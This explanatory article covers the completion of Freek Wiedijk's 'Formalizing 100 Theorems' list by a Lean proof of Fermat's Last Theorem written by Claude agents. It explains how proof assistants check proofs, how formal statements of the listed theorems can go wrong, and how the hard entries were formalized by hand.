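# The completion of the "Formalizing 100 Theorems" list

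## The list, proof assistants and what happened in September 2026

*Formalizing 100 Theorems* is a web page where Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Radboud University Nijmegen, tracks who has written computer-checkable proofs of 100 well-known theorems. The 1 November 2026 revision lists a proof for every theorem, and Wiedijk writes that the fraction done "seems to be 100%".

The last entry to be formalized was Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT), which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but nobody had a version detailed enough for a program to check from beginning to end. The website of Lean, the program that eventually checked the proof, had for some time described FLT as the only item left on Wiedijk's list. On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that FLT had been formalized. According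 to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), agents running its model Claude (copies of the model that work through long tasks largely on their own) wrote the whole proof in eleven days.

According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the last open step closed at about 10 pm US Eastern time on 17 August. The result became public eighteen days later, after a recheck of the full proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who started a community project to formalize FLT in 2024, compiled the code himself and ran a separate checking tool on it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reported that the proof checks out and completes a "20-year-old benchmark". He added that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about FLT from it, because he was already 99.9% sure of the existing proof.

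### Where the list came from

Wiedijk did not choose the theorems, as he notes on the page. They come from "The Hundred Greatest Theorems", a 1999 ranking by Paul and Jack Abad. A set of 2023 slides about the proof assistant ACL2, also titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, gives the Abads' three criteria: "the place the theorem holds in the literature", "the quality of the proof" and "the unexpectedness of the result". None of these concerns how hard a theorem is to formalize. So the irrationality of the square root of 2 comes first, and Fermat's Last Theorem is number 33, right before the divergence of the harmonic series, which students prove in a few lines.

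The earliest trace of Wiedijk's interest in the list is a short message, headed *List*, to the mailing list of the proof assistant Mizar. The archive files it under November 2002. Wiedijk offered the 100 theorems as ideas for new Mizar articles and asked which of them Mizar's library already contained. At that point the list served to take stock of work that people had done for other reasons, some of it before the Abads ranked the theorems. David Wheeler, who keeps a page on the list for the proof assistant Metamath, dates Norman Megill's Metamath proof of Cantor's theorem (entry 63) to August 1994.

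The exact date the web page went up is harder to establish. It existed by March 2007, because Wiedijk's *The QED manifesto revisited* directs readers to it and gives that month's count as 77 of the 100. The remaining 23 theorems took another nineteen and a half years. People had begun deliberately working through the list before 2007. A blog post, *Isabelle Theorem Proving* (2008), recalls a project called "Top 100 Theorems" at the University of New South Wales and National ICT Australia that formalized theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle from November 2005 to February 2006. Buzzard's "20-year-old" is therefore about right.

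In December 2008 Wiedijk discussed the list for a much larger audience in "Formal Proof – Getting Started", an article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Its main examples were HOL Light and Mizar, which Wheeler points out then had the most theorems from the list. Wheeler also observes that others judge proof assistants by their score on the list, "rightly or wrongly". Wiedijk never claimed that much for it. He calls the list "arbitrary" in the 2007 paper and "rather arbitrary" on the web page, where he also describes most of its theorems as rather elementary.

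### What a proof assistant does

A proof in a journal is an argument that convinces trained readers. It omits steps they can fill in and relies on other papers. A formal proof includes every step. Harrison (2008), in the same volume of the *Notices*, defines it as a proof in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed repertoire of steps, so that a purely mechanical process can verify it. A proof assistant is a program built around such a language. Users write definitions, statements and proofs in it, and the program checks every step. Formalization is the work of putting a theorem and its proof into this form, and the word also refers to the result.

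Definitions take up a surprising share of the work. A proof assistant starts without definitions of prime numbers, circles or integrals. Someone has to define each of these in terms of simpler things, then prove the ordinary facts about them that textbooks take for granted. In Metamath, according to Wheeler, constructing the complex numbers from the axioms of set theory involves 3,014 theorems. To avoid repeating such work, each proof assistant has a library of definitions and proved theorems on which new work can build. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a library that a large community of volunteers maintains. In June 2016, the listed theorems that had been proved in Metamath depended on 12,151 of the 28,366 theorems in its main database, and most of those 12,151 were general-purpose facts that many entries shared.

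The regress stops at the axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. In Metamath's main database, these are the usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC. Lean has a different foundation and adds three axioms to it, which the example below introduces.

A modern proof assistant is a large piece of software with an editor, search tools and a lot of automation, and it surely contains bugs. To make its results trustworthy anyway, designers usually include a small component, the kernel, that only checks finished proofs against the rules of the logic. The rest of the program can find proofs by any method, since the kernel checks the result. Because the kernel is small, other people can also write their own. Wheeler lists five programs that routinely verify Metamath's database, written in five programming languages by more than five people. One of them checks the whole database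 in under five seconds.

Even when a proof assistant has checked a proof, the definitions and statements may not mean what their author thinks they mean, in which case the proof is correct but proves something else. Wiedijk (2012) calls this the only serious way in which mathematics checked by the best of these programs can still have problems.

### A short proof in Lean

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura designed and first released in 2013, is the proof assistant used for the FLT proof. Here is a Lean proof of the simplest case of entry 68 on the list, the sum of an arithmetic series. It shows that twice the sum 0 + 1 + … + n equals n(n + 1).

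```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_to (n : ℕ) :
    2 * (∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i) = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, mul_add, ih]
    ring
```

The top line loads Mathlib. The two lines starting at `theorem` name the result and state it formally. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, including 0, and `Finset.range (n + 1)` is Mathlib's term for the finite set 0, 1, …, n. (A newcomer might well write `Finset.range n`, which stops at n − 1, and then try to prove something false.) At this stage Lean checks only that the statement makes sense, for instance that every name in it has a definition and that both sides of the equation are numbers of the same kind. It does not yet check whether the equation holds.

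The proof starts after `by`. It consists of commands, which Lean users call tactics, and each of them changes what remains to be proved.

- `induction n` replaces the goal with two others. One is the equation for 0. The other is the equation for n + 1, with the equation for n available as an assumption under the name `ih`, for "induction hypothesis". Lean checks that the goal has the form that the induction principle needs.
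- `simp` deals with the case of 0. It simplifies both sides with facts from the library until nothing is left to prove.
- `rw` makes three substitutions in the case of n + 1. The Mathlib theorem `Finset.sum_range_succ` splits the last term off the sum, `mul_add` multiplies out the bracket, and `ih` puts n(n + 1) in place of twice the shorter sum. For each substitution Lean checks that the expression to be replaced actually occurs in the goal. If it doesn't, the line fails with an error.
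- `ring` proves what is left, which is n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 1 + 1). It handles equations that follow from the ordinary rules for adding and multiplying.

Every tactic produces a piece of a completely explicit proof, far longer than the nine lines above, and Lean passes the assembled proof to the kernel for checking. In Lean's logic a statement is a *type* and a proof of it is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of type ℕ. The kernel works out the type of the object it receives and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. A bug in `ring` could therefore make Lean fail on a true equation, but the bug alone could not make the kernel accept a false one.

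Suppose the author gets stuck on the last line. Lean allows the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and other theorems can already use the unfinished one. This helps the author plan a long proof from the top down, by writing the main steps, putting `sorry` under each, and filling them in one at a time. But it also means a file can compile without being a complete proof. The command `#print axioms sum_to` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through the library, and a forgotten `sorry` appears in that list as `sorryAx`.

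A finished theorem in ordinary Lean mathematics depends on at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes objects equal once a definition has put them in the same group, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one, without specifying which. It is Lean's form of the axiom of choice, and together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

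The same test applies to a theorem of any size. Anthropic reports that the FLT proof, at about 13 million lines, uses only these three axioms and contains no `sorry`, and that its statement of the theorem matches the one already in Mathlib.

### How the page counts

A theorem on Wiedijk's page counts as done once someone has formalized it in any proof assistant. The 100% is therefore a combined figure, and no single proof assistant needs to have all 100. In March 2007, for example, 77 of the theorems had been formalized, but HOL Light had only 63 of them and no other proof assistant had more than 38.

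Wiedijk also limits the page to formalizations from proof assistants that have a significant number of the theorems, or that have one which none of the others has, so it is not meant to be a complete record. He learns of additions at least partly from the people who make them. Wheeler, for example, asks anyone who adds a theorem in Metamath to write to Wiedijk. Because one person keeps the tally this way, the wording "seems to be" is sensible.

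Wiedijk underlines the difficult proofs. Someone the page identifies only as "John" (presumably John Harrison, who wrote most of the HOL Light entries) says the rest pose no serious challenge "given a week or two".

| No. | Theorem | What it states | Proof assistants shown on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | Sum of an arithmetic series | A formula for sums such as 1 + 2 + … + n | 11 |
| 11 | Infinitude of primes | There is no largest prime number | 12 |
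| 49 | Cayley–Hamilton theorem | Every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation | 5 |
| 5 | Prime number theorem | The number of primes up to x is roughly x divided by its natural logarithm | 4 |
| 16 | Insolvability of higher degree equations | No general formula with roots solves equations of degree five or more | 3 |
| 24 | Undecidability of the continuum hypothesis | The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers | 3 |
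| 33 | Fermat's Last Theorem | For n > 2, no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ | Lean, from 2026 |

Nearly everyone has formalized the easy entries, since they make good first exercises and any decent library needs them. Entries further down the table have fewer formalizations, often credited to whole teams. Four people share the credit for the insolvability theorem in the proof assistant Rocq, and another four for the continuum hypothesis in Isabelle. The page also lists an AI for entries other than FLT. It credits the HOL Light version of the continuum hypothesis to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that of Green's theorem (entry 21) to Claude Code and Harrison together.

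Most of these names have a link marked "statement" next to them, which leads to the theorem as the author wrote it in the proof assistant's language. This is the part of a formalization that readers have to judge themselves, because the kernel cannot check whether it expresses the intended theorem.

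## Turning a theorem's name into a formal statement

The list gives only names, such as "Pythagorean Theorem" and "Bezout's Theorem", without formal statements, so anyone who formalizes an entry must first decide what to prove. A few names don't refer to a theorem. Entry 86, "Lebesgue Measure and Integration", is a whole subject, and the Lean community's *100 theorems* page, which covers the obsolete Lean 3, gives a definition of the integral for it. For entry 74, the principle of induction, the page gives the definition of the natural numbers, from which Lean generates the principle automatically.

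Wiedijk gives authors a lot of freedom in how they state a theorem. In Commelin's *Remaining 100 theorems* (2024), a discussion thread about the entries that Lean still lacked, a Lean user asked in November 2024 whether any one of the many versions of the isoperimetric theorem (entry 43) would be enough to cross it off. Buzzard commented in the thread that Wiedijk has "a very liberal interpretation of what counts".

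Contributors to Mathlib often ask for more than the list requires. In the same thread, Joseph Myers objected to an unfinished proof of Ceva's theorem (entry 61) because it covered only triangles in a plane. He wanted a theorem about simplexes, the analogues of triangles in any dimension, with triangles as a special case at the end. A general version takes more work at the start, and people who learned the theorem at school may not recognise it, but later authors can use it in situations the first author never considered.

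The library also limits the choice. Sébastien Gouëzel wrote in the thread that he regarded Green's theorem (entry 21) as a case of Stokes' theorem, which Mathlib lacked because it had no differential forms. An author could wait for those or write a narrower statement with existing definitions. Similarly, problems for Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization should be ones that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup.

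### One title, several statements

Entry 1 is the irrationality of the square root of 2. *The Top 100 Theorems in Isabelle*, a web page that collects the Isabelle statements, has this:

```
corollary sqrt_2_not_rat: "sqrt 2 ∉ ℚ"
```

The symbol ℚ stands for the rational numbers and ∉ for "is not in". The corollary follows from a more general theorem on the same page, which states that the square root of every prime is irrational. Both use the library's function `sqrt`. A sceptical reader should look that function up, or at least find the library theorem that `sqrt 2` squared is 2, because the corollary would still be true if somebody had mistakenly defined `sqrt` to give π for every input.

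The ACL2 version does not use a root function. It assumes `(equal (* x x) 2)`, which means x · x = 2, since ACL2 puts each operation before its arguments. It concludes that x is real but not rational, with the second part written as `(not (rationalp x))`. Readers have less to look up, and the theorem also applies to the negative root. But showing that such an x exists takes a separate theorem, whereas `sqrt 2` in Isabelle is always some real number.

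For entry 3, the denumerability of the rational numbers, Isabelle has a single line:

```
theorem rat_denum: "∃f :: nat ⇒ rat. surj f"
```

There is a surjective function f from the natural numbers to the rationals, so the sequence f(0), f(1), f(2), … contains every rational number, possibly with repeats. This does not imply that there are infinitely many rationals, since there is also a surjection from the natural numbers to every nonempty finite set. "Denumerable" often means countably infinite, so a strict reader would also want the theorem to state that there are infinitely many rationals, which is easy to prove.

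The surjective form makes sense, though, because entry 22, the non-denumerability of the continuum, is the opposite claim about the real numbers, written `∄f :: nat ⇒ real. surj f` in Isabelle. In ACL2, David Russinoff proved a stronger result for the rationals. He defined one function from the integers to the rationals and another back, and proved that they are inverses, which gives an explicit bijection. It pairs the rationals with all the integers, however, so a reader who wants the natural numbers has to add a bijection between the integers and the natural numbers.

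The choice of definitions matters most in entry 4, the Pythagorean theorem. Isabelle's version is about three points A, B and C in a real inner product space. This is a vector space with a product u · v of any two vectors, like the dot product in the plane, and the length of u is the square root of u · u. The lemma assumes `orthogonal (A - C) (B - C)` and concludes:

```
(dist B C) ^ 2 + (dist C A) ^ 2 = (dist A B) ^ 2
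``` Two vectors are orthogonal when their product is 0. Now write u for A − C and v for B − C, the two sides that meet at C. The third side is A − B = u − v, and its squared length is

(u − v) · (u − v) = u · u − 2(u · v) + v · v.

Most of the proof comes from defining the right angle at C as u · v = 0, which makes the middle term disappear and leaves the theorem.

Buzzard used this entry as his example of how liberal Wiedijk was. As he remembered it, the Isabelle version defined distance in the plane by the usual coordinate formula. The lemma above is more general, since it holds in any number of dimensions and even in spaces of functions, but his point is still valid. For someone who thinks of the theorem as a consequence of Euclid's axioms, its content has moved into the definition of length. A proof from the axioms would be much longer, and the result would be harder to use with the rest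 of the library.

The formal statement given for a theorem's name can also depend on the logic. Metamath has a second database for intuitionistic logic, which omits the law of excluded middle (the principle that every statement is either true or false). According to Wheeler, two theorems on the list, the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem and the number of subsets of a set, are equivalent to that law in intuitionistic logic. Under those titles, the database therefore has proofs that the usual theorems cannot be proved there.

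### Titles that fit two theorems

"Bezout's Theorem" (entry 60) can mean two things. One, usually called Bézout's identity, is that for any integers a and b there are integers x and y such that xa + yb is the greatest common divisor of a and b. For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, which equals (−1) · 12 + 1 · 18. The other is a theorem of algebraic geometry, that two curves given by polynomials of degrees m and n meet in exactly mn points, as long as they have no piece in common and the count includes complex points, points at infinity and the multiplicity of each intersection.

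The entries prove the fact about whole numbers. Isabelle's lemma states that `x * a + y * b = gcd a b`, where a function called `bezout_coefficients` computes x and y. The lemma also holds in other systems with a suitable division with remainder, such as polynomials over a field. The Lean and HOL Light versions concern the same identity. *Formalizing 100 Theorems* credits twelve proof assistants with the entry, about as many as for the infinitude of primes. The theorem about curves would be unlikely to have so many, because even stating it requires a definition of intersection multiplicity.

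The name "Pick's theorem" (entry 92) also confused at least one expert. The theorem gives the area of a polygon whose corners are grid points, but Jireh Loreaux wrote in Commelin's thread that he had always taken it for the Schwarz–Pick theorem of complex analysis.

### Titles that are hard to state at all

The independence of the parallel postulate (entry 12) is a claim about what the other axioms of geometry cannot prove. The usual way to establish such a claim is with two models. In one, all the axioms hold. In the other, all of them hold except the parallel postulate. HOL Light has this form, although no parallel lines occur in its first theorem about the postulate. The point a is the corner of an angle with b on one side and c on the other, and t is a point inside the angle. The theorem concludes:

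```
?x y. between b (a,x) /\ between c (a,y) /\ between t (x,y)
```

In HOL Light, `?` means "there exist" and `/\` means "and", so the formula means that some segment through t, from x to y, has its ends on the two sides of the angle, extended beyond b and c as far as necessary. This is true in ordinary space, but a companion theorem shows that it fails in a non-Euclidean geometry, where t can be too far out for any such segment to exist. The two theorems prove independence only together with the proofs that the remaining axioms hold in both models, so a reader has to find those proofs as well.

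Isabelle's version of the undecidability of the continuum hypothesis (entry 24) also uses models. One half assumes that a set M is countable, that it is transitive (elements of its elements are also in it), and that `M ⊨ ZFC`, which means that the axioms of ZFC are true in M. It concludes that M is contained in a countable transitive set N with the same ordinal numbers, for which `N ⊨ ZFC ∪ {⋅¬⋅CH⋅⋅}`. This means that ZFC is true in N and the continuum hypothesis is false there. The other half provides an N in which the continuum hypothesis is true. Anything that ZFC proves is true in every model of ZFC, so if a set like M exists, ZFC can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis.

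That last condition is part of the theorem, and ZFC cannot prove it (unless ZFC is inconsistent). Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn chose a different statement in Lean. They defined formal proofs from ZFC and showed that no such proof exists for the continuum hypothesis or for its negation. This is closer to the theorem's name, but readers have to check a definition of "proof".

The short statement of the Four Color Problem (entry 32) is that four colours are enough for any map in the plane. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, calls this "somewhat of a cheat" and supplies the missing definitions. A map is a set of regions in the plane that do not overlap. It is *simple* if each region is open (does not include its border) and connected (in one piece). If regions did not have to be connected, a country could own distant colonies that need its colour, and some maps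 would require more than four colours.

Two regions are *adjacent* if their borders share a point that is not a corner, and a corner is a point that touches at least three regions. Excluding corners is also necessary. If a large square were cut into four smaller ones, and regions that met only at the central point counted as adjacent, all four squares would need different colours and the area outside them would need a fifth. Corners don't have to be isolated points. Gonthier describes a map with wildly oscillating borders on which a whole line segment consists of corners.

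With these definitions, the theorem's statement in Rocq (then called Coq) is again short. It is `(simple_map m) -> (map_colorable (4) m)` for every map m, where the arrow means "implies".

Gonthier counts about 30 lines of definitions for maps and about 200 for the real numbers. Anyone who understands these definitions knows what the theorem means. The remaining 60,000 or so lines are proof, which the program checks.

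### The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem

FLT needs far less. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, gives the final statement from Anthropic's code. It has four lines:

- `theorem fermat_last_theorem` only gives the theorem a name.
- `(n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n)` introduces the exponent n, which can be any natural number, and the assumption that n is at least 3. The label `hn` lets the proof refer to this assumption.
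- `(a b c : ℕ)` introduces a, b and c, also natural numbers. The rest of this line, `(ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)`, assumes that each is greater than 0. Without these assumptions the theorem would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.
- `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` is the conclusion: aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It holds for every choice of n, a, b and c that meets the assumptions.

The statement uses only natural numbers, their order, addition and powers. In Lean a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number, and the library defines powers by the rules a⁰ = 1 and aⁿ⁺¹ = aⁿ · a. The statement contains no subtraction, division or real numbers, which have unfamiliar conventions in Lean. It also contains none of the advanced objects from the proof, so an odd definition in the proof cannot change what the theorem means. According to Anthropic, the one-line statement of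 the goal was the only Lean that people wrote in the project.

Mathlib already had its own version. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* first defines `FermatLastTheoremWith`, the claim for a given exponent and a given number system with suitable addition and multiplication. The claim is false in some systems, such as the real numbers, where 1³ + 1³ is the cube of the cube root of 2. The next definition fixes the system to the natural numbers, and the last, `FermatLastTheorem`, requires the claim for every exponent from 3 upwards. On Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem* page, part of the leaderboard for AI formalization, the theorem to prove is therefore written as just `FermatLastTheorem`. This keeps the statement short, but a reader has to unfold three definitions to see what it means.

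Mathlib includes theorems that test these definitions. The *Documentation Verification Report*, an index of the file, lists `not_fermatLastTheoremFor_one` and `not_fermatLastTheoremFor_two`, which prove that the claim fails for exponents 1 and 2, as it should (3² + 4² = 5²). Another theorem shows that for a given exponent the versions for natural numbers, integers and rationals are equivalent. A wrong definition would probably have made one of these theorems impossible to prove. Anthropic's build also derives Mathlib's version from the elementary one above.

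### How statements go wrong

A false statement is the least dangerous kind of error, since nobody can complete its proof, but people or AI agents may lose days trying. During the FLT project, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one of them approved a false lemma. Anthropic recounts that a second agent found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof, by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Trying concrete values, especially small and degenerate ones, is also the best general test of a statement. For example, setting a = 0 shows in one line that FLT is false without `0 < a`.

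Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect, because they make a theorem far too easy:

```lean
theorem too_easy (n a b c : ℕ) (h₁ : 3 ≤ n) (h₂ : n < 3) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  omega
```

No n is both at least 3 and less than 3, so the tactic `omega`, which handles simple inequalities, derives a contradiction from the hypotheses and completes the proof, even though the theorem covers no case. A formalizer can check for this error by looking for an example that satisfies every hypothesis, or by replacing the conclusion with `False` and seeing whether the proof still works. For example, Gonthier's Four Colour Theorem assumes a system R that satisfies the axioms of the real numbers, so he also constructed such a system, which rules out a contradiction in those axioms.

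In practice, hypotheses more often exclude some cases than all of them. Isabelle's formula for quartic equations (entry 46), as stated on *The Top 100 Theorems in Isabelle*, uses only real numbers and assumes that certain auxiliary numbers exist, among them D and E with prescribed squares. For the equation x⁴ − 1 = 0, these squares are 4 and −4, and no real number has the square −4. The theorem is correct, but it does not apply to this equation, which has the real solutions 1 and −1. The HOL Light version uses complex numbers and does not have this gap.

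A wrong definition is harder to notice, because the proof can succeed and the theorem can look right. Suppose somebody defines a prime as a natural number whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Then 1 is prime. There are still infinitely many primes and the proof still works, so nothing seems wrong until someone tries to prove that factorization into primes is unique. Such errors can be caught by proving a few facts that must follow from any correct definition, in this case that 2 is prime and 1 is not.

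Sometimes the code next to a title states a different result. For the Königsberg bridges problem (entry 54), the Isabelle collection displays a lemma about joining trails in two separate graphs with a new edge. The corresponding HOL Light theorem lists the four land areas and seven bridges and states that no walk crosses every bridge exactly once. The Isabelle files may well contain the right theorem, but a reader has to open them to find out. Readers can check for a mismatch by covering the title, putting the formal statement into words, and then comparing the two.

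Conventions cause the most surprises for newcomers. In Lean and several other proof assistants, every operation must give a result for every input, so 1/0 is defined as 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is also 0. In *618*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Mario (2015) says that Metamath excludes 0 from the domain of division, and 1/0 is the empty set. Dominic Mulligan, quoted in the same message, says that the proof assistant Agda requires a proof that the denominator is not zero. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, argues against a logic with a special "undefined" truth value, because mathematicians would have to give up classical logic.

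A reply in *Division and Mod by 0*, a thread on the Rocq forum, argues that the convention does not weaken a proof, because a formula proved without assuming a nonzero denominator is also proved for a denominator of 0. This is right for formulas that hold for all numbers, such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, but it is less reassuring when a theorem asserts that something exists. "There is a real number x with 1/x = 0" is false in any textbook, but x = 0 proves it in Lean, where 1/0 = 0.

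Several entries on the list depend on such conventions but are still correct. Isabelle's formula for Pythagorean triples (entry 23) has a = p² − q² in the natural numbers, where the right-hand side is 0 if p is smaller than q. But the theorem also assumes that a is odd, which excludes 0. In Lean 3 the sum of the numbers below n is `n * (n - 1) / 2`, again in the natural numbers, where division rounds down. For n = 0, `n - 1` is 0 instead of −1, but the product is 0 either way. The division is always exact because n(n − 1) is even.

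Isabelle's partition theorem (entry 45) equates the sizes of two sets of partitions. Isabelle assigns size 0 to every infinite set, so the equation would hold trivially if both sets were infinite. Both are finite, and the HOL Light version includes this fact in the theorem, so readers can interpret it correctly without knowing the convention for infinite sets.

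## How people formalized the hard entries by hand

The difficult entries on the list each took months or years, and the people who formalized them worked in much the same order. They chose a written proof that suited their proof assistant, listed the definitions and theorems missing from its library, and formalized those first. Then they split the main argument into lemmas, proved the lemmas and cleaned up the code. These stages overlapped because people often discovered a missing prerequisite only when they got stuck on a proof. The choice of written proof mattered most because it determined how much they had to add to the library.

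### Choosing a proof

The prime number theorem (entry 5) has been a test of this choice, because different people formalized two very different proofs of it. The theorem states that π(x) · ln x / x tends to 1 as x grows, where π(x) is the number of primes up to x. The ratio approaches 1 slowly, from about 1.08 at one million to about 1.03 at 10¹⁷. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved the theorem in 1896 with complex analysis, the calculus of functions of a complex variable. In 1948 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found proofs that don't use complex analysis. Mathematicians call these proofs "elementary", but they are more intricate than the analytic ones.

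Jeremy Avigad and three collaborators chose Selberg's proof for their formalization in Isabelle. In *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues (2006) explain that Isabelle's library had only a minimal theory of the complex numbers and little real analysis. It also lacked a good theory of integration, so they had to remove even the mild uses of calculus in textbook versions of the proof. For this they could draw on work by Cornaros and Dimitracopoulos, who had stripped Selberg's proof to its essentials to show that a weak system of arithmetic is enough to prove the theorem.

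Selberg's argument repeatedly improves a bound. Let ψ(x) be the sum of ln p over all prime powers pᵃ up to x, and let R(x) = ψ(x) − x. The prime number theorem is equivalent to R(x)/x tending to 0. Chebyshev had already shown that |R(x)| ≤ ax for some constant a. Selberg showed that if such a bound holds for all large enough x, then |R(x)| ≤ (a − ka³)x also holds for all large enough x, where k is a fixed positive number. Repeating this step gives a decreasing sequence of positive constants. Its limit L must satisfy L = L − kL³, so L is 0. The argument consists of calculations with sums, logarithms and inequalities, and Isabelle's library had at least the basics for these.

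John Harrison formalized an analytic proof of the prime number theorem in HOL Light. The logician Robert Solovay had challenged the field to do this and predicted that it would be beyond proof assistants for decades. Wiedijk printed the challenge in a book in 2006. Harrison (2008) presented his formalization of a short proof by Donald Newman in *Formalizing an Analytic Proof of the Prime Number Theorem*. Newman's proof relies on Cauchy's integral formula, a central theorem of complex analysis, which Harrison already had in his library after years of working towards it. He had published a construction of the real numbers in 1992, a theory of Euclidean space in 2005 and basic complex analysis in 2007.

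Harrison judged that the analytic proof itself took less work than Selberg's, but almost certainly more if one counts the library. Selberg's proof was the quicker way to complete the entry in 2004, but Harrison's approach did more for later formalizers. Lawrence Paulson and Wenda Li ported his library to Isabelle, and Eberl writes in *Nine Chapters of Analytic Number Theory in Isabelle/HOL* that his own work would have been impossible without it.

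The continuum hypothesis (entry 24) involved a similar choice, between versions of forcing. Paul Cohen invented forcing in 1963 to show that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis. Forcing adds new sets to a model of set theory in a way that controls which statements are true in the enlarged model. Many accounts start from a countable transitive model, like the set M in Isabelle's version of the theorem. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) uses a variant by Dana Scott and Robert Solovay, in which statements can have truth values other than "true" and "false".

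The truth values form a complete Boolean algebra. It has a top element ⊤ for "true", a bottom element ⊥ for "false", usually many elements in between, and operations for "and", "or" and "not" that obey the ordinary laws of logic. Every theorem of ZFC has the value ⊤, so ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis if it has the value ⊥ in some algebra. If it has the value ⊤ in another algebra, ZFC cannot refute it either.

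This variant avoids countable transitive models and several theorems that people would otherwise have to formalize first. It also splits into parts that Han and van Doorn could develop in parallel, such as the general theory of these truth values and the construction of the sets.

### Building the missing library

Lean's logic is a type theory, so Han and van Doorn needed a model of set theory inside it. Mathlib already had an ordinary one, which Mario Carneiro had contributed:

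```lean
inductive pSet : Type (u+1)
| mk (α : Type u) (A : α → pSet) : pSet
```

A set here consists of a collection of labels α and a function A that assigns a set to each label. The assigned sets are its elements. Han and van Doorn added a third component, a function that gives each label a truth value, so that one set can be an element of another to an intermediate degree.

They still had to find the right algebras. For the first half of the theorem, one can picture a table of zeros and ones with a column for every natural number and a row for every ordinal below ω₂, which is two sizes of infinity above the natural numbers. Each row describes a set of natural numbers. The algebra makes all the rows different, so there are more sets of natural numbers than the continuum hypothesis allows. They had to prove separately that ω₂ keeps its size in the new model.

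Han and van Doorn finished formalizing the proof that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis in April 2019 (*A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis*, 2019). By January 2020 they had also formalized the other half, that ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis, which needed far more set theory. They found no written account of this half purely in terms of Boolean truth values, so they combined conventional proofs from two sources with a construction from an exercise in a third.

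Even a simple definition in a library can create extra work later. Avigad's team defined f = O(g) to mean that, for some constant C, |f(x)| ≤ C|g(x)| for every x. Under this definition, x + 1 = O(x²) is false for the natural numbers, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Mathematicians usually ignore such exceptions. The team avoided them by writing x + 1 or |x| in place of x, and then had to prove extra lemmas to simplify the resulting expressions.

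To formalize the Four Color Theorem (entry 32), Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research needed a way to describe a map without a picture. Written proofs usually treat a map as a graph in the plane and rely on the reader to see what is inside and what is outside. Gonthier used *hypermaps*. A hypermap is a finite set of objects called darts with three functions e, n and f, such that applying f, then n, then e returns every dart to itself. In an ordinary map, each edge has two darts. Applying e repeatedly takes you from dart to dart around an edge, n around a corner and f around a region.

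A hypermap is planar if E + N + F = D + 2C, where E, N and F are the numbers of cycles of the three functions, D is the number of darts and C is the number of connected pieces. A program can check this equation by counting. In an ordinary map in one piece, D = 2E and C = 1, so the equation becomes Euler's formula for polyhedra, N − E + F = 2.

Gonthier recalls in *Formal Proof* that this part took a few years to sort out. For example, he had to define what it means to cut a map along a ring of regions and glue it back together. A drawing makes it obvious that the whole map is planar exactly when both pieces are, but he found this much harder to prove than he had expected.

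### Splitting the proof into lemmas

A team can work up from the prerequisites or down from the theorem. In *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, Best, Birkbeck and four colleagues (2025) give good reasons for working down. They prove the theorem for every exponent that is a regular prime, which includes all odd primes below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. The theorem was easy to state because Mathlib already had the statement. The known proofs all have two cases, depending on whether the exponent p divides one of the three numbers in the equation.

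The team finished the first case in October 2022, after a little less than a year. The second case depends on a lemma of Ernst Kummer's that is easy to state but hard to prove. They stated the lemma, assumed it, and completed the second case before deciding how to prove it. Modern proofs of the lemma use class field theory, a large body of number theory that Mathlib lacked. The team found a proof that uses old theorems of David Hilbert's, numbers 90, 91, 92 and 94, instead. Only Theorem 90 is well known today, and the team had not heard of the others when they began.

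They reduced Kummer's lemma to Theorem 94, then Theorem 94 to Theorems 92 and 90, and Theorem 92 to Theorems 91 and 90. Mathlib already had a general version of Theorem 90. Working backward from the goal, they knew that each step brought them closer to it, and they were less likely to formalize definitions that the proof would not use. They could still have arrived at a lemma too hard for them. The method also suits theorems like FLT better than theorems whose statements already need many new definitions.

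Larger groups need a written plan. Lean projects use a *blueprint*, which splits the proof into small numbered steps for human readers. Patrick Massot wrote the software for it. A blueprint has a mathematical text with full definitions and proofs, and a graph that shows which results depend on which. Results that are ready to formalize are blue in the graph.

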